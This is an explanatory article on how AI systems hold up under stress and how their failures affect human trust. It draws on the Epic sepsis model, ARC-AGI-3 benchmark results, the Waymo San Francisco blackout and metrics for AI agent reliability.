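# How AI systems hold up under stress, and how their failures affect trust

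## What resilience and trust mean

Resilience is a system's capacity to withstand a disturbance, to keep working at a reduced level if necessary, and to recover. Trust is a person's attitude that a system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises questions about both because AI systems encounter conditions unlike their training data, depend on parts that break, and attract people who want them to fail. Engineers study how the systems hold up under this kind of stress, while psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction study how people gain, lose and regain trust in machines. The two fields rarely interact. The first addresses whether a system deserves trust and the second whether people trust it, and people can easily trust a system that doesn't deserve it or distrust one that does.

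### Robustness, reliability and resilience

Suppose Hospital A and Hospital B each use an AI system to flag suspicious chest scans, and both replace their scanners. The new images look slightly different. At Hospital A, the system's accuracy slips from 95% to 94% and stays there. At Hospital B, it falls from 95% to 60%, but a monitoring program raises an alarm within the hour and radiologists take over the reading. By the next morning, engineers have adjusted the software and restored its accuracy to 95%.

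Robustness is how well a system keeps its performance when inputs or conditions change. Hospital A's system is robust. Hospital B's software is not, but the hospital is resilient, and much of that resilience comes from its radiologists and engineers rather than the software.

Reliability is how dependably a system does its intended job over a stated period and under stated conditions. If Hospital B's software had run for three years on the old scanner without trouble, it would count as reliable, but no one could have predicted from that record what would happen with a new scanner. IEEE's *Resilience*, an overview from the engineers' professional body, uses bridges to explain how reliability differs from resilience. A reliable bridge does not fail under the loads its designers planned for, while a resilient one still offers some service after an extreme event, or returns to service quickly.

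The usual reference for AI is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, takes its definition of robustness from an international standard: a robust system performs about as well in many different circumstances. The chapter counts AI systems as resilient if they can withstand unexpected harmful events or unexpected changes in their surroundings or use. They also count if they can maintain their functions and structure through change and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". A paragraph later, the chapter describes resilience more narrowly, as "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event". Hospital A's system meets the wider definition, but the narrower one barely applies because the system hardly departed from normal function.

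NIST's computer-security glossary lists several more definitions, from different government documents. Under one, a system only has to maintain required capability in the face of adversity. Under others, it has to keep operating under stress, even in a degraded state, and recover "in a time frame consistent with mission needs". The time limit matters because a system may recover too late to be of use.

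NIST treats resilience as one part of security, which also covers avoiding attacks and protecting against them. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026), a chapter on AI that runs on devices such as sensors and vehicles, instead distinguishes security mechanisms, which try to prevent a compromise, from resilience mechanisms, which keep the service going when prevention is incomplete.

Researchers also use the word "resilience" loosely. Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues found in *Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that most AI studies that mention resilience mean only one part of it, such as robustness to attacks or to hardware faults. Some measure how well a system absorbs a shock but not how fast it recovers, and another compares only recovery rates. A buyer who is told that an AI system is "resilient" may therefore know nothing about what happens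 after it fails.

### The resilience curve

Engineers measure resilience by plotting performance over time. The line runs level, drops when a disturbance hits, and climbs back. Most call this a resilience curve, although *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) reasonably argues for "performance curve" because the vertical axis shows performance.

Somebody has to choose what that axis measures, and the same event can look mild on one measure and severe on another. For a server, it could be the share of incoming requests it handles. This is the example in *RESMETRIC* (2025), which presents a software package that calculates measures of resilience from such a curve. IEEE's examples are customer-minutes of outage for an electricity grid and maintained clinical capacity for a hospital network.

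The usual summary of the damage is the area between normal performance N and actual performance P, from the start of the disturbance to full recovery:

L = ∫ [N(t) − P(t)] dt

If performance drops at once and then recovers in a straight line, the area between normal and actual performance on a graph over time is a triangle, so the loss is half the depth of the drop times the recovery time.

| | Deep, short failure | Shallow, long failure |
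|---|---|---|
| Lowest performance | 40% | 70% |
| Depth of the drop | 60 points | 30 points |
| Time to recover | 10 hours | 30 hours |
| Rate of recovery | 6 points an hour | 1 point an hour |
| Loss | ½ × 60 × 10 = 300 percentage-point-hours | ½ × 30 × 30 = 450 percentage-point-hours |

On a server that receives a steady 1,000 requests an hour, the shallower failure loses more requests than the deep one, 4,500 compared with 3,000. A drop to 70% can go on for 30 hours partly because it looks tolerable on the dashboard in any given hour.

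*Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of disruptions on metro lines, finds four families of resilience measures in the engineering literature: depth, duration, rate and area. These measures can rank the same failures differently. Suppose the service becomes useless below 50%. The deep failure then leaves users with nothing for the first hour and 40 minutes, while the shallow one never falls below 50%, so the shallow failure is better by that test. Which measure to use depends on what people need the service for.

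Real curves often have a flat bottom, where performance stays down before any repair begins, so the triangle becomes a trapezoid. If the deep failure goes unnoticed at 40% for five hours, those hours add 60 × 5 = 300 percentage-point-hours. That is as much as is lost during the whole ten-hour repair, so the total loss doubles.

The answer also depends on where the analyst marks the start and end of each stage. Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, object that marking these boundaries by hand makes the results hard to reproduce, so they trained machine-learning classifiers to do it. Their data came from 457 simulated runs of wireless networks, in which one, two or three of the four transmitters failed 40 seconds into a 200-second run. They then applied the classifiers, without retraining, to 270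 simulated episodes of severe weather at an airport. The best classifiers' average error in the overall resilience measures was under 1% for the networks and between 1.65% and 9.56% for the airport. These results are encouraging, but all the data were simulated. In the network runs, performance always returned to its old level, so the researchers treated the period after recovery as part of the normal stage. They did not test whether a system came out of the event better prepared for the next one.

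A more basic limit is that conclusions from a single curve apply only to that event and situation, as *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) points out. A system with a small loss may have faced an easy disturbance. The paper also points out that the area combines the system's ability to absorb a disturbance with its ability to recover from it.

*Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (2024) applies this method to groups of AI programs that act in a shared environment, comparing their performance before, during and after each disruption with a reference curve. A score below 1 means performance below expectations. Resilience also has to be balanced against other aims. Moskalenko and colleagues describe proposals to tune a system by maximising ηJ + (1 − η)R, where J is performance under normal conditions, R is an overall measure of resilience, and η is the weight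 the designer gives to J.

### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

These curves leave out the user. Research that includes users mostly uses one of two definitions of trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of work on why people use automation badly, defines trust as an attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals "in situations characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about people at work, defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another party.

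A person can have a favorable attitude toward a system without being willing to take a risk on it. Someone may think well of driverless taxis and still not put a small child in one, because the possible loss outweighs the good opinion. Below, "trust" means the attitude. Neither definition includes action. Mayer and Davis, restating the 1995 definition in a later study, separate trust from its outcomes, which are various kinds of risk-taking. When the other party is a machine, the action is reliance, which means accepting, checking or rejecting the system's output. According to Lee and See, trust guides reliance when the automation is too complex, or the situation too unforeseen, for a person to understand it fully.

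*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) argues that trust exists to help people cope with risk, so a person who perceives no risk can't be said to trust. The person has to see an outcome as both unwelcome and possible. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score meets this condition, since the score could be wrong and the applicant could default. A volunteer whom a researcher asks whether they trust an AI's answer to a trivial question doesn't meet it if they already know the answer. On this view, such experiments measure neither trust nor whether the system deserves it.

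That would disqualify much research. Jacovi and colleagues sorted seven datasets from ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language-processing systems, by how much effort the task takes a person and how serious a mistake would be. Only two or three met the cut-offs for both. The cut-offs were rough, with text length standing in for effort. A low-stakes questionnaire still records people's opinions, but those opinions are weak evidence of what people will do when a mistake would be serious.

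Even with real stakes, people's answers to a trust questionnaire can conflict with their recorded behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, notes that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) likewise cites work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system that gave it. Conversely, a person who trusts a system may still check its output because checking takes ten seconds. Answers and behaviour can also differ because a questionnaire measures a general impression, while people decide case by case whether to rely on a system.

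Behaviour is also hard to interpret, because a user who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer alone. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore records the user's own decision first, then counts how often the user switches when the AI disagrees. Agreement also doesn't show whether the AI was right, so Raees and Papangelis separate over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice).

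*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. But the correlation was negative within each of the three explanation conditions the study lists (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35, the middle one not statistically significant). A reversal like this can arise when groups differ from one another on both measures, so the pooled correlation may reflect differences between groups more than differences between people. On this evidence, it would be unwise to treat a trust score as a stand-in for behaviour.

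Trust is warranted when it matches what the system can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is undertrust. Jacovi and colleagues use a stricter, causal definition, in which trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness produced it. For example, a user might trust an accurate system because its screens look expensive. The level of trust is correct, but it would stay the same if the system became inaccurate. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing for this by measuring trust before and after secretly making the system better or worse. If the trust is warranted, it should change. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) calls trust that matches the system's ability "appropriate" and notes that it need not be warranted in the causal sense. Appropriate trust is easier to measure, but knowing whether trust is causally warranted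 is more useful for predicting what happens after a failure.

### From a disturbance to a change in reliance

A failure affects a user's trust in several steps. Guo and Yang (2020) give an example in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. A doctor's office moves an appointment, which is the disturbance. A home robot's calendar is not updated, so the robot reminds its elderly owner of the old date, which is the error. The owner does not double-check the calendar, so the error goes undetected. The consequence is a wasted trip. At the office, the owner sees what went wrong and trusts the robot less. After enough such experiences, the owner's reliance also changes, and they stop following the reminders blindly.

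Each step in this sequence can happen without leading to the next. If the robot's software had compared its calendar with the doctor's, the error would have gone no further. If the mistake had concerned something the owner never learned about, the owner's trust would have stayed the same, even though it wasn't justified.

A disturbance may be a component fault, a distribution shift or an adversarial attack. A distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use, as with the new scanners. An adversarial attack is input, data or instructions that someone chose in order to make the system fail. Errors can spread further in an AI agent, a system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools such as browsers, databases or code.

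Detection often starts with the system's own confidence scores, which can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Confidence calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the system is right. Discrimination is how well the scores separate correct answers from errors. A system that attaches 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores have no discrimination and can't help identify the wrong answers. Scores that do discriminate make abstention possible, which means declining to answer or act, or passing the case to a person, when an error is likely. Graceful degradation limits the consequences of an error by falling back to reduced but safe service instead of failing outright. Trust repair is an action taken after the user has seen the failure, such as an apology, an explanation or a correction, that is meant to raise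 trust again.

Trust changes over time. Guo and Yang criticize most studies for taking a "snapshot" of it, usually with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment. Two people can give the same score while one's trust is rising and the other's is falling. Guo and Yang base their mathematical model on three patterns from earlier experiments: present trust depends heavily on trust a moment before, failures usually affect trust more than successes do, and trust stabilizes with repeated use.

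The trust curve need not follow the performance curve. At Hospital B, accuracy had fallen to 60% before the alarm sounded, but the staff still trusted the system as much as they had the day before. This was overtrust, and nobody could have noticed it at the time. By the next morning accuracy was back at 95%, but a radiologist who had spent the night re-reading scans might well keep double-checking the system for weeks.

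## Failure when conditions differ from training

Hospital B's software failed on the new scanner because of the way developers build such systems. They adjust a model until its average error over a large set of training examples is as small as they can make it. If x is an input, y the correct answer and f(x) the model's output, they are trying to minimize

R_P(f) = average of loss(f(x), y) over cases drawn from P

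where P is the distribution, or mix of cases, that the training examples came from. Given enough examples, a model that does well in training will usually do well on fresh cases from P too. But if the cases in use come from a different distribution Q, a low R_P puts no limit on R_Q.

A low average error can also hide a weakness the model already had in training. Suppose a model misreads 2% of sharp scans and 40% of blurred ones, and 5% of the training scans are blurred. Its average error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%. At a clinic where half the scans are blurred, the same model misreads 21%. If the training set had contained no blurred scans, the developers would not have known how well the model would read them.

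A robustness test covers only the changes its designers specified. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, found 28 open-source tools for such tests, most of which focus on deliberate attacks rather than ordinary changes such as weather or a worn sensor. By January 2026, 22 of the 28 had gone at least 180 days without a change to their code. A tool without recent updates may still work, but developers can't assume it suits current models.

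The system also gives no warning when it fails this way. A program that sorts chest scans into "suspicious" and "clear" will assign any image to one of those two classes, even a photograph of a cat. Its confidence score comes from the same calculation, fitted to the same training data, so the score can be high even when the answer is meaningless. A plain classifier has no check for unfamiliar input, though engineers can add a separate one.

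### Three kinds of distribution shift

Researchers classify shifts from training conditions by whether they change how common each input is, P(x); how common each correct answer is, P(y); or how likely an answer is to be correct given the input, P(y|x).

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given an input, P(y|x), stays the same. Suppose a plant-identification app was trained on summer photographs and is used in January. The correct label for an oak hasn't changed, but the app may misidentify one because its training data included few leafless trees. The shift would not harm a model that had learned P(y|x) perfectly for every possible input, but real models learn it well only for the kinds of inputs that were common in training.

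In label shift, the frequency of each class, P(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x|y), stays the same. Flu, for example, is more common in January than in July but causes the same symptoms in both months. P(y|x) therefore changes as well, and a patient with a cough is far more likely to have flu in January.

In concept drift, the relationship between input and answer, P(y|x), changes. For example, if a house sells for more than an identical house did five years ago, a price model fitted to the old sales will now underestimate prices. Concept drift is hard to catch early because the inputs can look the same as before, so someone has to compare the model's estimates with new sale prices.

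### How a good alarm becomes mostly wrong

Label shift can ruin a system's usefulness even when the system itself doesn't change. Suppose an alarm goes off for 90% of patients who have a disease (90% sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of those who don't (90% specificity). A hospital first uses it on a ward where 20% of patients have the disease, then extends it to all admissions, where 2% do. The share of alarms that are correct falls from about 69% to about 16%.

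| Per 1,000 patients | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| True alerts | 180 | 18 |
| False alerts | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 180 ÷ 260 = 69% | 18 ÷ 116 = 16% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The share of alerts that are right is the positive predictive value. With sensitivity s, specificity c and disease rate π, it is

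PPV = sπ / [sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)]

Decreasing π makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The model is unchanged, but the share of alerts a nurse can expect to be correct falls from about two in three to about one in six. Overall accuracy is 90% in both places, so a manager who monitors only accuracy will not notice the problem. The total number of alerts also falls, from 260 to 116.

This case is easy to predict, because anyone who knows the new disease rate can calculate the new PPV in advance. In real hospitals, sensitivity and specificity tend to change too, since a place with more of a disease often has sicker and more complicated patients overall.

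### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic had developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation, a trade publication. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

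*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases, and only 12% of the flagged hospitalizations involved sepsis.

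Some of the gap came from a stricter test rather than from new patients in a new hospital. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), study co-author Karandeep Singh explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that test partly by following what doctors have already noticed. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that its definition was of little use to a hospital. The study can't separate how much of the drop came from the patients and how much from the definition.

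Later work gives better evidence that the model's performance depends on where it is used. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarizes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggest this is because sepsis is harder to tell apart from very sick patients' other problems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across outside evaluations.

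Conditions also changed suddenly for the sepsis model when COVID-19 arrived. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total daily alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the university switched them off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission.

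The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so these figures don't show whether the alerts became less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and the patients who remained were sicker on average, so more alerts may have been the correct response. The first warning came from overloaded nurses, not from the software.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees, a different type of model from the first, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had retrained it. The new version beat the old one at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84. This is a real improvement, but the second version was already live during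 the study. Its alerts could have prompted the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would inflate its measured accuracy.

The sites still differed a great deal. Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare, in Georgia, needed one of 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. Label shift can't be the whole explanation. Among the encounters in the analysis, sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth in Cleveland (4.1% against 1.8%), so by the alarm formula a larger share of Michigan's alerts than of MetroHealth's should have been correct. With MetroHealth's specificity of 96%, about 39% of Michigan's alerts would have been correct. Only 13% were, because Michigan's specificity was 83%.

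Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem of live alerts by running the second version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. Over 198,494 encounters, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Changing the definition changed the AUROC almost as much as changing health systems did in the four-site study, which makes it more plausible that definitions explain a good part of the original gap. At one threshold, the model caught 82% of cases and gave a false alarm for 19% of patients without sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of encounters, so about 11% of the alerts were correct.

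Epic told the researchers in the four-site study that, in August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version and 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the second.

### New games for language models

The sepsis model does one narrow job, so it is fairly clear when conditions have changed. The large language models behind current chatbots and AI agents learned from so much text that it is hard to name a task that is certainly new to them. Testers therefore invent tasks and keep them private. ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, contains 135 small puzzle games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by making moves. *Schema* (2026), a paper on software agents for unknown environments, reports that 25 of the games are public, 55 are for tests that the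 organizers run, and 55 are for a competition.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's own paper, describes a score that rewards learning in few moves. To score a level, the human action count is divided by the AI's and the result is squared, so an AI that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1%. Levels are weighted by their number, so an AI that finishes only the first three levels of a five-level game can earn at most (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 40%. A low score may therefore mean that an AI could not work out the game, or only that it took many more actions than a person.

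The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that when ARC-AGI-3 launched, people with no preparation had solved every game and no leading model had reached 1%. Six months later, the results were very different.

| Model | When (2026) | Standard test software | With the developer's context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | March | 0.37% | – |
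| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | by July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The two right-hand columns differ in what the model retains between moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The alternative uses features designed by OpenAI that also preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long histories. With these features on, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting. That is 34 points above its best result on the standard software, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

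So some of what looked like an inability to cope with novelty was forgetting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made this argument in July. The 38.3% is OpenAI's own measurement. A rise from 7.8% to 38.3% would be nearly fivefold, not the threefold in the title, so the two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol probably come from different sets of games. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted the general point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he says that settings any customer can use are fair, but software built around the benchmark is not. This distinction is justified because Anthropic's Opus 4.6, using hand-made software, had scored 97.1% on a game the software's makers knew and 0% on one they didn't.

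Astra's result is strong evidence that a current model can work out unfamiliar rules from a few observations. With the developer's context management, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. This counts against the claim that these models fail whenever the rules are new.

It is much less certain how far the skill extends. The test games were secret, but their format had been public since March, so developers could have trained on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Opus 5 and compares its result with those on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on this genre of puzzle,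 though his test can't show what Anthropic trained on. Witness is also one person's benchmark, and these results predate Astra.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence, and notes that the games are small, have fixed goals and respond the same way every time. It is also clear from the start that there are rules to discover, and the player can experiment and see the result of every move. The sepsis model had none of these advantages when COVID-19 arrived, and a language model that handles routine paperwork won't have them if a regulation changes overnight. Success at new games also doesn't show whether a model behaves consistently when someone rewords an instruction or a tool breaks.

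### The San Francisco power cut

A driverless car can't use trial and error to get through a junction, so Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, lets its cars request a check when their software is uncertain. eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025) reported that a fire at an electricity substation on December 20, 2025, cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals.

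Waymo's engineers had planned for dark traffic signals. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), which the company published three days later, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation that they have made the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but their requests spiked and formed a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

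*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) gives a worse picture than Waymo's account. It describes cars that froze mid-ride across the city, and videos of several standing in the road with their hazard lights flashing. The two accounts are compatible, since the cars could have made thousands of successful crossings and still failed many times. But Waymo published the number of signals its cars got through without saying how many cars stopped, how many requests they sent or how long they waited, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate.

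A backlog like this can grow quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five. If a power cut pushes the rate to 30, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. Staffing that looks generous on an ordinary day is enough only if cars run into trouble at different times, and a power cut gives them all the same trouble at once. Each car could handle a dark signal, but a test of one car at one junction would not have revealed what happens when so many cars meet one together.

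According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stranded robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the jam could mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

As the outage went on and officials asked residents to stay off the roads, Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then announced a fleet-wide software update that gives the cars information about regional outages so they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and extend its training for police and fire crews. Waymo said it had set up the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

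The update should shorten the queue by having cars request fewer checks. In its account, Waymo doesn't say how often a check had changed what a car did. Little is lost if that almost never happened, but if the checks were catching real mistakes, the cars will now make some of them at junctions where the traffic lights are out.

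## Inconsistent behaviour and tool faults in AI agents

Waymo published how many dark traffic signals its cars crossed but not how often the cars got stuck. Developers of AI agents leave a similar gap when they publish only an average success rate, often based on one attempt at each task. An airline deciding whether to let an agent handle refunds also needs to know whether the agent would answer the same request the same way tomorrow, whether it still works when a customer words a request differently or a database times out, and how much damage its mistakes do.

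### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose the airline tests two agents. Agent A solves the same 80% of requests every time and never solves the rest. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving any given request each time it tries.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in five attempts at a random task | 80% | 99.97% |
| Five successes in five attempts at a random task | 80% | 33% |
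| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The airline can find out which requests A gets wrong, perhaps group bookings, and send those to its staff. It can't do that with B, because any request might fail. Two customers with identical claims may also get different answers from B. B is still better for some jobs. A programmer who can test each answer and try again would prefer B, because it almost always succeeds within five attempts, while A fails the same fifth of the tasks however often it tries.

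Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and the chance of k successes in a row pass^k. The Working Prototype's newsletter article *Build for reliability* reports early results from τ-bench, a test built on simulated customer-service conversations. The best agents solved fewer than half of all tasks on a single attempt, and fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks on all eight attempts.

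Outcome consistency is a measure from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They define it as

C_out = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. For agent A, p is either 1 or 0, and both give a score of 1. For agent B, every task gives (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. A task that succeeds half the time scores 0. No agent with an 80% average can score below 0.36, because spreading the failures evenly over all tasks is the least consistent way to fail.

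An earlier preprint of the paper miscalculated this measure. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, the old formula overestimated the variation between runs by a factor of K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs (1.25 for five runs). Any task with mixed results therefore came out below zero, and the software raised it to 0. A task with four successes out of five scored 0 in the preprint and now scores 0.36.

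The corrected measure still overestimates consistency when there are few attempts. Over five runs, agent B will succeed every time on some tasks by luck. Those tasks will look perfectly consistent, so B would average about 0.49.

### The four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They took this list from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers don't accept a good average as proof of a safe system. US aviation regulators, for example, aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of agent metrics, has since adopted several of their measures.

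This use of "reliability" is broader than the engineering one. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the engineering definition doesn't yet fit agents, because researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a failure and can't list in advance the websites, tools and instructions that an agent will encounter.

**Consistency** covers how an agent works as well as whether it succeeds. One measure compares how often the agent uses each type of action from run to run, and another compares the order of the actions. A third tracks cost:

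C_res = exp(−average of σ/μ)

where σ is the standard deviation of a resource, such as money or computing time, across runs and μ is its mean. If costs typically vary by half their mean, the score is e^(−0.5) = 0.61. The overall consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources. For some jobs a high score would be a drawback, since a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time isn't much use.

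**Robustness** compares accuracy before and after a change:

R = accuracy with the change ÷ accuracy without it, with a maximum of 1

The researchers calculate robustness separately for tool faults, changes in the format of data and tools, and rewordings of the task. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The score is relative to each agent's own starting accuracy, so a mediocre agent can score very high. The most robust agent on the dashboard scores 0.99 but completes only 50.3% of its tasks.

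**Predictability** depends on how confident the agent is in its work, which the researchers ask it to rate from 0 to 100 after each task. For calibration, they sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. For discrimination, they use the AUROC, as in the sepsis studies, but with successes and failures in place of patients with and without sepsis. The Brier score combines the two:

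P_Brier = 1 − average of (c − y)²

where c is the confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

**Safety** has a narrow meaning here: how often an agent breaks the rules of its task, and how serious the violations are.

R_safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 6.4% of runs, with an average severity of 0.6, scores 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.96.

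The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would still get a high average.

### What happened with 15 models

The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and May 2026. One of their two benchmarks was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds under the airline's rules. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

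Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in its output, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They also had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reword each task five ways in the style of real users, including typos. One formal question about Paris became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" In other runs, they changed formats, for example from 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM, or injected timeouts, server errors and other faults into tool calls with a probability of 0.2.

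Over 24 months of releases, accuracy climbed steadily but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but often in a different order, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways.

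Most agents coped almost perfectly with tool faults, but the test was gentler than its fault rate of 20% suggests. In Rabanser and colleagues' pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail, which happens on 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The result is good evidence that agents can handle an occasional fault, but not that they could work with a tool that fails one time in five.

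Rewording caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where several models' accuracy dropped sharply. The researchers think this is because a slight misreading on GAIA can lead the agent to run a completely different web search, while an airline agent has so few valid actions that it often makes the same booking change anyway.

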